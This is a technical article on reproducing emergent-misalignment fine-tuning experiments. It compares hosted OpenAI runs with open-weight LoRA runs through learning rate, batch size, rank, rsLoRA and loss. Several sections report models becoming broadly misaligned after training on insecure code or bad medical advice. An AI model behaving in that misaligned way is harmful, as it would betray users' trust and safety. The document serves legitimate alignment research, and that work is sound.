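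*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared constant and cosine schedules by training Qwen3-8B with LoRA on two datasets at three batch sizes, which gave six pairs of runs at each peak rate. At 1e-4, the constant schedule reached a lower validation loss in all six pairs, by 0.0175 on average. At 3e-4 the two schedules were about equal, and at 1e-3 the cosine schedule had the lower loss in all six pairs, by 0.045 on average. We would expect this if the constant schedule trains about twice as hard, since that helps when the rate is too low and hurts when it is already high enough. At 3e-3 the constant runs became unstable.

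OpenAI doesn't disclose its learning-rate schedule, so even someone who learned the peak rate of a hosted run would know its cumulative rate only to within a factor of about two. The checkpoints that OpenAI saves after each epoch may also be unevenly spaced in cumulative rate. In a three-epoch run with linear decay, the first epoch accounts for 56% of the total, the second for 33% and the third for 11%.

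### Fitting 1,500 steps into 43

Sometimes a researcher wants fewer, larger batches than the hosted run used, for speed or to match another paper. Suppose the hosted run took 1,500 steps at a constant learning rate of 1e-5. Covering the same 6,000 examples in 43 steps requires batches of about 140, 35 times as large. To keep the cumulative rate at 0.015, the new learning rate has to be 0.015 / 43, or about 3.5e-4.

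Another common rule is to multiply the rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. The square root of 35 is 5.9, so this rule gives 5.9e-5, about a sixth of the other answer.

Which one is right depends on how noisy the gradients are. With little noise, nearly every step moves a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, so a run with a thirty-fifth of the steps needs 35 times the rate to cover the same distance. With a lot of noise, it needs only 5.9 times the rate. Averaging over 35 times as many examples cuts the noise by a factor of 5.9, and because Adam divides by the size of the noisy gradient, the useful part of each step becomes 5.9 times as large at the same learning rate. Raising the rate by another factor of 5.9 makes the useful part 35 times as large, which offsets the smaller number of steps.

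*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives the square-root rule for Adam, and *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a different derivation. The full rule in the 2022 paper also changes Adam's other settings. When the batch grows by a factor κ, β₁, which controls how slowly Adam forgets old gradients, becomes 1 − κ(1 − β₁). Starting from the usual value of 0.9, a 35-fold increase would give −2.5, which is not a valid weight for an average. The full rule therefore can't be used beyond a tenfold increase, and applying only its square-root part to a 35-fold increase is a guess.

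*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* puts the right exponent between 0.5 (square root) and 1 (linear). The paper's reason for going above 0.5 is that Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps and may adjust too slowly when the noise changes.

Measurements on language models differ even more. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems with LoRA at many learning rates. The best rate was 2e-4 at batch size 16 and 1.1e-3 at batch size 128, a 5.6-fold rise for an eightfold increase in batch size, or an exponent of 0.83. This estimate is fragile because, at batch size 16, a rate of 3.6e-4 scored 19.93%, against 20.00% for the best rate. Treating 3.6e-4 as the best would lower the exponent to about 0.55. O'Neill and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 to 64 and found that the best LoRA rate barely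 changed, rising by about 17% per doubling in the smaller Qwen models and not at all in Llama.

| Basis | Exponent | Learning rate for 43 steps |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, Llama | 0 | 1e-5 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, smaller Qwen models | 0.23 | 2.3e-5 |
| Square-root rule | 0.5 | 5.9e-5 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.83 | 1.9e-4 |
| Equal cumulative rate | 1 | 3.5e-4 |

The three measured exponents describe how the best learning rate changes, not how to keep training equally strong. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, runs with smaller batches took more steps and reached a lower loss. Keeping the rate at 1e-5 while cutting the steps to 43 would make training much weaker.

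Since arithmetic leaves a range this wide, it is better to keep the hosted batch size, with gradient accumulation if necessary, than to convert it. Keeping the batch size also avoids a weakness of LoRA. In experiments with 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, regardless of rank. But if a service uses full fine-tuning with large batches, an open LoRA run that copies its batch size may still learn less, even at the best learning rate.

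### Starting points for the learning rate

With the steps and batch size fixed, the researcher still needs a learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) is the usual starting point. It trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3, a public collection of instruction-following examples, at a range of learning rates with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 in the fitted formula). For runs under about 100 steps, the post suggests about 15 times, but calls the evidence anecdotal. Its explanation is that LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so changes to the A matrix have almost no effect at first, and a short run spends more of its time in this slow phase.

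The post also gives a formula for the best rate, based on the model's hidden size, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token between layers. As printed, the formula can't be right, because it gives a learning rate of 1 for full fine-tuning at a hidden size of 2,000. The missing piece is a base rate, which appears in Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for Tinker:

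learning rate = 5e-5 × M × (2000 / hidden size)^P

M is 1 for full fine-tuning and 10 for LoRA. P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models, so the best rate hardly depends on size in Qwen but falls considerably in larger Llama models:

| Model | Hidden size | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 4.9e-5 | 4.9e-4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2.9e-5 | 2.9e-4 |
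| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 1.7e-5 | 1.7e-4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 4.6e-5 | 4.6e-4 |

According to the same documentation, using the formula raised the loss by less than 0.5% compared with an exhaustive search. In Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study*, the default learning rate was 2.8e-4 and the best rate in the search was 3e-4.

O'Neill and colleagues partly disagree. They trained nine Qwen and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets from business customers. The best LoRA learning rate was 1e-3 at every size in both families, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement about LoRA may come from the learning-rate schedule. Schulman's team used a constant rate, while O'Neill and colleagues used cosine decay. With cosine decay, a peak of 1e-3 gives an average of 5e-4, which is close to the formula's values for Qwen.

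The ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning rates is harder to reconcile, because each group used the same schedule for both methods. O'Neill and colleagues tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, so their ratio of 33 is approximate, and their fitted formulas don't determine it precisely. Their runs were also short, mostly a few hundred steps or fewer, which should raise the ratio. Thinking Machines has also changed its figure. An older version of its LoRA guide recommended 20 to 100 times the full fine-tuning rate. However, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the original post, used a LoRA rate only ten times the full fine-tuning rate (1e-5 and 1e-6) in a reinforcement-learning run, and the two reward curves matched.

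The ratio matters for reproducing hosted runs because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Suppose someone leaked that OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-4o at a learning rate of 1e-5. If that was a LoRA rate, the open LoRA run could start at 1e-5, but if it was a full fine-tuning rate, the equivalent LoRA rate would be between 1e-4 and 3.3e-4.

### The best rate may not be the matching rate

These formulas predict the learning rate that gives the lowest loss. A hosted default may be well above or below that. In the *Finetuning* forum thread, one user claimed without evidence that OpenAI had set the rate "quite high" while it was hidden from users. Better evidence comes from the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where the model learned the task almost as well at about a thirtieth of the default rate. The default was therefore far higher than the task required, although it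 may still have given the lowest loss.

Loss is also a poor guide to the exact learning rate because it changes so little near the optimum. In the reference results in Thinking Machines' *SL Hyperparameters*, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a test loss of 0.4853 at a rate of 1e-4 and 0.4842 at 4e-4 (with LoRA ranks of 1 and 2), even though each step moves the weights four times as far at the higher rate.

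The usual open recipe for insecure code uses a learning rate of 1e-5, about 1/46 of the 4.6e-4 that the formula gives for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The recipe's larger alpha makes up only part of the difference. If OpenAI's default is anywhere near the best rate for GPT-4o, the open models in the original comparison were trained much more weakly than GPT-4o.

The formula's rate may still be too high for some reproductions. Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3-235B at 2e-4, less than half the formula's rate for Qwen models, and the model lost about half its coherence even on secure code. Their batch size of 4 may be part of the reason. The formula has no term for batch size, and Thinking Machines recommends batches of around 128. Under the square-root rule, going from 128 to 4 would lower the formula's rate to about 8e-5, well below the 2e-4 they used. Thinking Machines isn't confident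 in its batch-size advice, however, and cautions that the square-root rule doesn't always hold in fine-tuning.

### A study that copied what it could

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, tried to match an open run to OpenAI's service as closely as the settings allowed. They trained GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to answer questions in a conversational tone, using five epochs and a batch size of 32 for all three. They set the learning-rate multiplier to 1.0 for the hosted models but found no explanation of it in OpenAI's documentation, and they only assumed that OpenAI uses LoRA. For Llama, they tried three peak learning rates and three LoRA ranks, and loaded the frozen weights at either 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

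The table shows the percentage of answers that passed a readability test for conversational tone, by number of training examples. The Llama rows use rank 64.

| Model | Learning rate | Untrained | 100 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | multiplier 1 | 29.4 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | multiplier 1 | 45.6 | 90.1 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 1e-4 | 22.4 | 32.0 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
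| Llama, 8-bit | 2e-4 | 22.0 | 77.5 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 1e-3 | 21.6 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 97.6 |
| Llama, 16-bit | 1e-4 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama, 16-bit | 1e-3 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

With 100 examples and the same epochs and batch size as the OpenAI runs, the 8-bit Llama model scored between 32% and 95% depending on the learning rate. At 1e-3 it did slightly better than OpenAI's models, but a team that had tried only 1e-4 would have concluded that OpenAI's models can pick up a style from 100 examples and Llama can't. With 9,000 examples, all the 8-bit runs scored about 97%, so the scores no longer showed the difference in training strength.

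These results also allow a rough test of whether the cumulative learning rate predicts the score. Marquardt and Brule's schedule averages about half the peak rate, which puts the cumulative rate for 8-bit Llama at around 0.008 both with 100 examples at 1e-3 and with 1,000 examples at 1e-4. Those runs scored 95.1% and 93.2%, so the cumulative rate predicted the outcome well even though the second run took about ten times as many steps. It failed at 16-bit precision, where 9,000 examples at 1e-4 and 1,000 examples at 1e-3 both had a cumulative rate of 0.07 to 0.08 but scored 50.8% and 93.0%. Marquardt and Brule suggest that rounding noise in the 8-bit weights may help training, but call this speculative. The cumulative rate can help narrow the search for a recipe, but the trained model still needs to be measured.

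### What more hosted runs can reveal

A multiplier of 2 doubles the hidden reference rate, which may differ between models. Microsoft defines it as the rate used in pretraining, which developers choose separately for each model. Two models may also respond differently to the same absolute rate. For instance, the formula's best rate for Llama-3.1-70B is about a third of its best rate for Llama-3.2-1B.

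On a single hosted model, though, multipliers give the ratios between learning rates. A researcher can therefore run two or three jobs with different multipliers but the same data, epochs, batch size and seed, and see how the behaviour responds to known relative changes in the rate. They can then train the open model at learning rates in the same ratios and look for the absolute rates that produce the same pattern.

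Suppose a hosted model trained on Marquardt and Brule's 100 examples scores 95% at a multiplier of 1 and 78% at 0.2. The 8-bit Llama model has nearly the same scores at 1e-3 and 2e-4, which are also a factor of five apart. For this dataset and pair of models, a multiplier of 1 would then correspond to about 1e-3. If the hosted model instead scored 95% at both multipliers, its training at a multiplier of 1 would have to be stronger than Llama's at 1e-3. You could not distinguish these cases with a single job at a multiplier of 1.

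Schreiber and Goldstein's two GPT-4o settings already give one such comparison. Nobody knows whether the misalignment gap shrinks steadily between them or drops suddenly. A third job at about 0.17 times the default, midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, would help answer this. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to track GPT-4o's progress by training on parts of the dataset in sequence, but small parts produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition they were looking for. Changing the multiplier avoids that problem because every job trains on the whole dataset.

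If no shift in learning rate makes the two patterns match, the difference between the models isn't only due to how strongly the service trained them. For example, one model may stay aligned at every learning rate that teaches it the task, while the other becomes misaligned at all such rates. Random variation between runs can obscure the pattern, so it helps to space the multipliers by factors of three to five and repeat at least one job with a new seed.

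## What do LoRA rank, alpha and layer choice do to training strength?

OpenAI discloses neither a LoRA rank nor an alpha, so an open-weight reproduction has to choose both. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up questions from the team behind the original insecure-code experiment, includes rank among the settings that still need testing. Rank mainly sets how much an adapter (the pair of matrices A and B whose product BA is added to a weight matrix) can learn in total. The size of the early updates depends on the learning rate and on the factor that multiplies BA. That factor is usually alpha/r, where r is the rank, which is probably why people confuse rank with training strength.

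### Why rank barely affects the first steps

The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. Training code draws every row of A from the same random distribution and starts B at zero, so the pieces differ only by chance. After the first step they all have the same expected value, D. The expected change in the weight matrix is then

(α/r) × rD = αD

and the rank cancels. When Thinking Machines compared ranks at the same learning rate, the early loss curves were so close that the team worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 did separate later in training.

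Kalajdzievski (2023) argued in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* that dividing by r slows learning at high ranks, and proposed dividing by √r instead. In this version, called rank-stabilized LoRA (rsLoRA), the rank doesn't cancel, and the first change is α√r × D, which grows with the rank.

In PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, a single flag switches between the two. For alpha = 64, it has this effect:

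| Rank | Factor on BA, ordinary LoRA | Factor on BA, rsLoRA | First update with rsLoRA, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 22.6 | 2.8 times |
| 32 | 2 | 11.3 | 5.7 times |
| 128 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 11.3 times |

Two teams can therefore both report rank 32, alpha 64 and a learning rate of 1e-5, yet their first updates can differ by a factor of 5.7 if only one team uses rsLoRA. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), citing the released training code, report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the original open-weight runs on insecure code used rsLoRA. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also used it.

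The flag also makes the original open recipe look less weak. Its learning rate is about 1/46 of the rate from Thinking Machines' formula, but Thinking Machines ran its experiments with ordinary LoRA and an alpha of 32. In that setup, a learning rate of about 1.1e-4, roughly a quarter of the formula's rate, would produce first updates as large as the original recipe's. The original open models may still have had weaker training than GPT-4o, but the gap is probably much smaller than the learning rates suggest.

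### Four settings, two of which matter

Besides the rank, four settings control an adapter's training: alpha, the scale of A's random starting values, and the learning rates of A and B (usually equal). Thinking Machines shows that with Adam, you can change all four and still get the same training run. For any positive p and q:

- divide alpha by pq
- multiply A's starting scale and its learning rate by p
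- multiply B's learning rate by q

Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so A is now p times as large throughout the run and B is q times as large. Their product is pq times as large, and the smaller alpha cancels this exactly. (The argument ignores the tiny constant ε in Adam's formula.) Only two combinations of the four settings affect the result:

- **alpha × A's starting scale × B's learning rate** sets the size of the first updates.
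- **A's starting scale / A's learning rate** sets roughly how many steps it takes to change A substantially.

The first combination leaves out A's learning rate because changes to A have little effect until B has moved away from zero. Changes to A have more effect as B grows, so learning speeds up even at a constant learning rate.

Suppose A and B are single numbers that start at 0.01 and 0, and each rises by 0.001 per step. Their product is 0.0002 after 10 steps, 0.0006 after 20 and 0.0012 after 30, so the third ten steps add three times as much as the first. Halving the learning rate cuts the product after 20 steps to 0.0002, a third of its original value. A LoRA run can therefore respond more than proportionally to its learning rate, which matters when adjusting the rate to match a hosted model.

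How soon this matters depends on the learning rate. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, an entry of A needs about 1,600 steps to move by the largest starting value at 1e-5, and about 35 steps at 4.6e-4. One epoch on the insecure-code data at a batch size of 16 has 375 steps, so at 1e-5 an entry would move at most about a quarter of that distance. The effect on the layer's output can come sooner, because small changes to thousands of entries can add up.

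### How the best learning rate changes with rank

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the learning rate should change with rank. They analysed very wide layers and large ranks, and replaced Adam with a simpler rule that moves every weight by exactly the learning rate. They looked for the learning rate that keeps each step's change to the layer's output from vanishing or exploding as the layer grows.

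| Starting values | Factor on BA | Predicted best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | proportional to 1/r | the same at every rank |
| A random, B zero | proportional to 1/√r | falls as r^(−1/4) |
| A random, B zero | constant | falls as r^(−1/2) |
| B random, A zero | 1 | the same at every rank |

They tested all of these except the 1/√r case, on language, image and vision-language models. With the constant factor, the best learning rate fell as the rank rose, and on most models it halved with each fourfold increase in rank, as predicted. In the two cases where it should stay the same, the best rates were usually within a factor of two. The search tried rates a factor of two apart, so it couldn't distinguish much finer differences.

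With a constant scaling factor, the best learning rate falls more slowly than 1/r as the rank r increases. It would fall as 1/r if it depended only on the first updates, which grow in proportion to r, but it depends on the later part of the run, when A and B have both moved and the change in BA grows roughly with the square of the learning rate.

This makes it hard to compensate for rsLoRA with the learning rate alone. At rank 32, dividing the rate by 5.7 restores the size of the first updates, but A then changes 5.7 times more slowly and the run speeds up less. Chen and colleagues' rule would divide the rate by only 2.4. To convert an ordinary LoRA run with alpha 64 into an equivalent rsLoRA run, a team should instead lower alpha to 11.3, which restores the factor of 2 and changes nothing else.

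For most of the models, the best learning rate for the setup with B random and A zero matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. If a hosted service uses full fine-tuning, a researcher could therefore search for the rate with LoRA and then train the whole open model at that rate. Searching with LoRA could save GPU memory, since in one experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, full fine-tuning needed more than twice as much as rank-256 LoRA. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the rates will match. It shows only that both fall in the same way as the model gets wider, and for RoBERTa-large, an older text model, the best rate for full fine-tuning was slightly lower.

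The theory also fits poorly with the rule that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. With the usual starting values, it predicts that the ratio between the two rates grows with the square root of the layer width. Thinking Machines found no such growth across 14 models and says it has no adequate explanation for the constant ratio.

### The size of the weight change

In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the learning rate, alpha and the starting values as different ways to control one quantity, the average squared entry of the weight change. They derive the same equivalence under Adam as Thinking Machines. To test it, they trained a small five-layer network with a total scaling factor of 16, split in various ways between alpha on one side and the starting values and learning rates on the other. The loss curves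 coincided across these splits. When they multiplied the learning rate by four and changed nothing else, the weights changed very differently.

They also argue that many improved versions of LoRA work because they produce larger weight changes. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples at a fixed learning rate of 2e-5 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary LoRA scored 31.5% at rank 16 and 40.3% at rank 128, while rsLoRA scored 39.0% and 50.4% at the same ranks.

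These gains may be due more to the learning rate than to rsLoRA. Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants and tuned the learning rate for each. One variant, PiSSA, starts A and B from the largest components of the original weight matrix instead of random values and zeros. With Gemma-3-1B, a batch size of 128 and a rate of 2e-5, PiSSA scored 11.8% on mathematics and ordinary LoRA scored 7.0%. At their best rates, PiSSA scored 20.7% and ordinary LoRA 20.3%. Across all the models and tasks, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found that several variants beat ordinary LoRA at low learning rates, but that the advantage shrank as ordinary LoRA approached its best rate.

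Switching to another LoRA variant without retuning the learning rate therefore changes the training strength. Many papers may have this problem, since fewer than 30% of the 64 LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues surveyed tuned the learning rate.

Researchers can use the size of the weight change to compare open runs on the same model, but not to compare those runs with a hosted one, because they would need the hosted model's weights.

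### When rank does limit learning

A low-rank adapter has limited capacity, which eventually slows its training. Thinking Machines trained models at ranks from 1 to 512 and found that the low-rank runs kept up with the high-rank ones at first, then fell behind. The higher the rank, the later this happened. After that point, the loss kept falling, but each step lowered it less.

A rough calculation shows whether adapter capacity is likely to matter for a particular dataset. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which neural networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the typical loss of a language dataset at around 1 bit per token. The total loss over the first epoch is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise the data. A rank-1 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, enough to store 6 million bits. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000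 replies, so even at an assumed 500 tokens each, memorising it would take at most about 3 million bits. A rank-32 adapter has 32 times the capacity of a rank-1 adapter.

By this estimate, capacity shouldn't limit the usual insecure-code runs. But the 2-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data and doesn't measure how fast an adapter learns. Training at two ranks, with ordinary LoRA and the same alpha and learning rate, is safer than relying on the estimate. If the lower-rank run falls behind partway through, its rank is probably too low.

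### Which layers get an adapter

A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapters only on the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learns more slowly, even on small datasets. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because on Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further improvement.

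A reproduction with adapters only on the attention matrices may therefore look resistant to harmful data because its training was weak. The common insecure-code recipe avoids this by putting adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices.

Adapters on only a few layers can change behaviour substantially. *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, an Alignment Forum post, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an adapter on a single layer. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* did something similar with a rank-1 adapter trained on harmful advice, but needed a higher learning rate and alpha. Training fewer layers changes the model less at a given learning rate, but raising the learning rate can make up for at least some of the difference.

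Rank is also ambiguous in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLP blocks, or experts. In its experiments, Thinking Machines divided the stated rank by the number of active experts. With eight active experts, an adapter described as rank 32 would have rank 4 in each expert, while another team might use rank 32 in each.

### Does rank itself change misalignment?

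In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI proposed that a LoRA adapter has limited room to build new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies a misaligned personality that the model already has and that would write such code. On this view, the adapter can't learn much at very low ranks, and at very high ranks it can learn the narrow skill directly, as full fine-tuning could. Misalignment should therefore peak at middle ranks.

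Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment started low, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The evidence is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. The misalignment rate was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, though it should disappear there if the hypothesis is right. Models with lower loss also answered in code more often, and the judge tended to mark those answers as incoherent, so they didn't count as misaligned. Above rank 192, the frozen weights were in 4-bit precision to save memory, so part of the decline coincides with a change in method.

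Training strength could also have produced the peak. Cundy used the original codebase but doesn't report the alpha or learning rate at each rank. If rsLoRA stayed on and alpha stayed fixed, the first updates at rank 512 were 16 times as large as at rank 2. The low-rank models may then have had too little training to become misaligned, and the high-rank models may have had so much that they answered in code. The steady fall in loss fits this explanation as well as Cundy's.

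Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern in the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

In Drake and Eberstadt's runs, misalignment was highest at rank 1, where Cundy's hypothesis predicts very little, and had nearly disappeared by rank 64, close to where Cundy found the peak. The two experiments used different models and prompt formats, and Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model per rank. Another of their LoRA runs on insecure code gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so chance could account for much of the pattern. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

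Their comparison with full fine-tuning is stronger. Across four seeds, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA on insecure code, and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. A difference in training strength doesn't easily explain this gap. They tried full fine-tuning at three learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5 and for one to three epochs, and never found more than 1.6% of coherent prose answers misaligned. In one run they also tested checkpoints from step 11 onwards. The model soon learned to write insecure code, but no checkpoint gave more than 0.75% misaligned answers.

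So the fine-tuning method can matter even when strength doesn't explain the difference, at least for this model and dataset. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned the same model about 22% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt also cite an OpenAI study in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o.

### Choosing a rank when the hosted one is unknown

For a few thousand short examples, rank 32 on all layers should provide more than enough capacity. A short comparison with rank 128 can confirm this, provided both runs use ordinary LoRA with the same alpha. With rsLoRA, the rank-128 run would start with updates twice as large, so the runs would differ in training strength as well as capacity.

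After that, it's best to keep the rank, alpha and layers fixed and match the hosted model's training strength by changing only the learning rate. If several of these change at once, it's hard to tell why the open model's behaviour changed.

The researcher should then repeat the matched run at a second rank, such as 4 or 8, and adjust the learning rate again if the strength no longer matches. If the model behaves the same at both ranks, the hosted service's unknown rank is less likely to explain a difference between the hosted and open models. If it becomes misaligned at one rank and stays aligned at the other, the researcher can't attribute such a difference to the models themselves.

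A full fine-tuning run is also worth adding if the budget allows. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* says it is certain that OpenAI uses a parameter-efficient method, such as LoRA, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, and Drake and Eberstadt's results show that the choice of method can determine whether misalignment appears. Papers should also report the actual factor on BA and which layers were adapted, since rank and alpha alone don't determine either.

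## Can training loss serve as the common measure?

OpenAI's results file gives the loss at every step, so a researcher can track it for a hosted run without access to the weights. Loss predicts misalignment fairly well among runs of one model on one dataset, but much less reliably between models, because raw losses aren't on the same scale and two models can fit the same data equally well yet behave differently on other inputs.

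### Ways to match on loss

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a hosted model's loss from 0.43 to 0.32, and the open model starts at 0.50 in the same units. The simplest method is to train the open model until its loss also reaches 0.32. Both models then predict the data equally well, but the open model's loss has fallen by 0.18 and the hosted model's by only 0.11. Another method is to match the size of the drop by stopping the open model at 0.39. Both models have then improved by the same amount, but the open model predicts the data less well.

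Matching the final loss makes more sense if misbehaviour depends on how well a model has learned the task, while matching the drop in loss makes more sense if misbehaviour depends on how much training changed the model. Usually nobody knows which is true. If the two models start at nearly the same loss, the choice hardly matters.

Both methods need the starting loss, if only to check that it is similar. The first row of a hosted results file covers one batch, so it gives a poor estimate. A researcher could get a better estimate by running a separate job with a tiny learning-rate multiplier and a validation file. That job should leave the model almost unchanged, so its validation loss would be close to the starting loss.

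Another option is loss progress, the share of a run's total fall that it has reached at a given step:

loss progress at step t = (starting loss − loss at step t) / (starting loss − final loss)

Loss progress, like task progress, reaches 100% at the end of every run, so it can compare checkpoints but not finished runs. It is also a poor guide to misalignment. In the medical-advice runs of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at 4% of loss progress in Qwen3-30B-Base, 51% in Qwen3-235B and 72% in GPT-OSS-120B. These percentages are rough because the checkpoints all fell within the first four steps, when the loss was dropping fast. To make loss progress comparable between finished runs, you could replace the final loss in the formula with the lowest held-out loss the same model reaches in a much longer run, so that a weak run would end below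 100%.

Comparing whole loss curves gives the most information. One run might reach a loss of 0.32 at step 100 and continue for another 1,400 steps, while another reaches 0.32 only at its last step. Their final losses are the same, but the first run kept changing the model for far longer after it had learned the data.

### Putting two models on the same scale

The reported loss is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are longer, it makes fewer predictions for the same text, and each prediction is harder on average. The usual correction is to convert the loss to bits per byte, as *Parameter Golf* (2026) does to compare small models with different vocabularies:

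bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the loss from nats, the units of the natural logarithm, to bits. A loss of 0.9 nats per token is 0.32 bits per byte if the tokens average 4 bytes, and 0.36 if they average 3.6. To match a hosted model that averages 4 bytes per token and has a loss of 0.9 nats per token, an open model that averages 3.6 bytes would have to reach 0.81 nats per token.

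Average token length depends on both the text and the tokenizer, so the researcher should measure it on the training replies. This is possible even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because OpenAI publishes their tokenizers.

The conversion works only if both losses count the same parts of each conversation. A chat template, the format that marks where each message begins and ends, can add tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly. If a 50-token reply has an average loss of 0.90 per token, including three such tokens in the average lowers the reported loss to 0.85. The open run's code shows exactly which tokens count, but OpenAI documents this only in part. The problem is worst with short replies because the template makes up a larger share of the tokens.

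Even when both runs count the same text, bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested the measure on untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should score them equally. But on English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte because one produced longer tokens.

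The size of this effect in a trained model is unclear. Comparing the fall in bits per byte should be safer than comparing final values, because the subtraction removes any tokenizer effect that stays constant during fine-tuning.

### Training loss and held-out loss

During the first epoch, the program records the loss on each batch before the model trains on it, so training loss is almost as good a measure as loss on held-out examples. From the second epoch on, training loss also falls because the model memorizes specific examples.

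*QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) reports a three-epoch run in which training loss fell well below validation loss. At step 300, training loss was 1.004 and validation loss was 0.997. By the end, they were 0.290 and 0.470. Training loss dropped abruptly at the start of the second and third epochs, when the model saw the same examples again. The paper also gives the average training loss over the whole run, 0.536, which is nearly twice the final value. Anyone matching a published training loss should check whether it is the final value or the average.

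Held-out loss is the safer choice after the first epoch, but in long runs it can rise without a matching fall in accuracy. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on worked reasoning for up to 32 epochs. Training loss approached zero and held-out loss rose substantially, yet accuracy kept improving. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), held-out perplexity (the exponential of the loss) had risen to 16 after 20 epochs at a learning rate of 2e-5, but accuracy was still above 70%.

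A run can pass through the same held-out loss twice, once as the loss falls and again as it rises, with much more training the second time. Training loss distinguishes the two points because it will be far lower at the second. Checking both losses matters most for small datasets, for which OpenAI's automatic settings may choose many epochs.

### Noise in short runs

The loss at a single step depends partly on which examples are in the batch. Suppose the losses of individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.3. With a batch size of 4, the loss at one step has a standard error of 0.15, and averaging the last 25 steps reduces this to 0.03. With a batch size of 128, the loss at a single step has a standard error of about 0.03.

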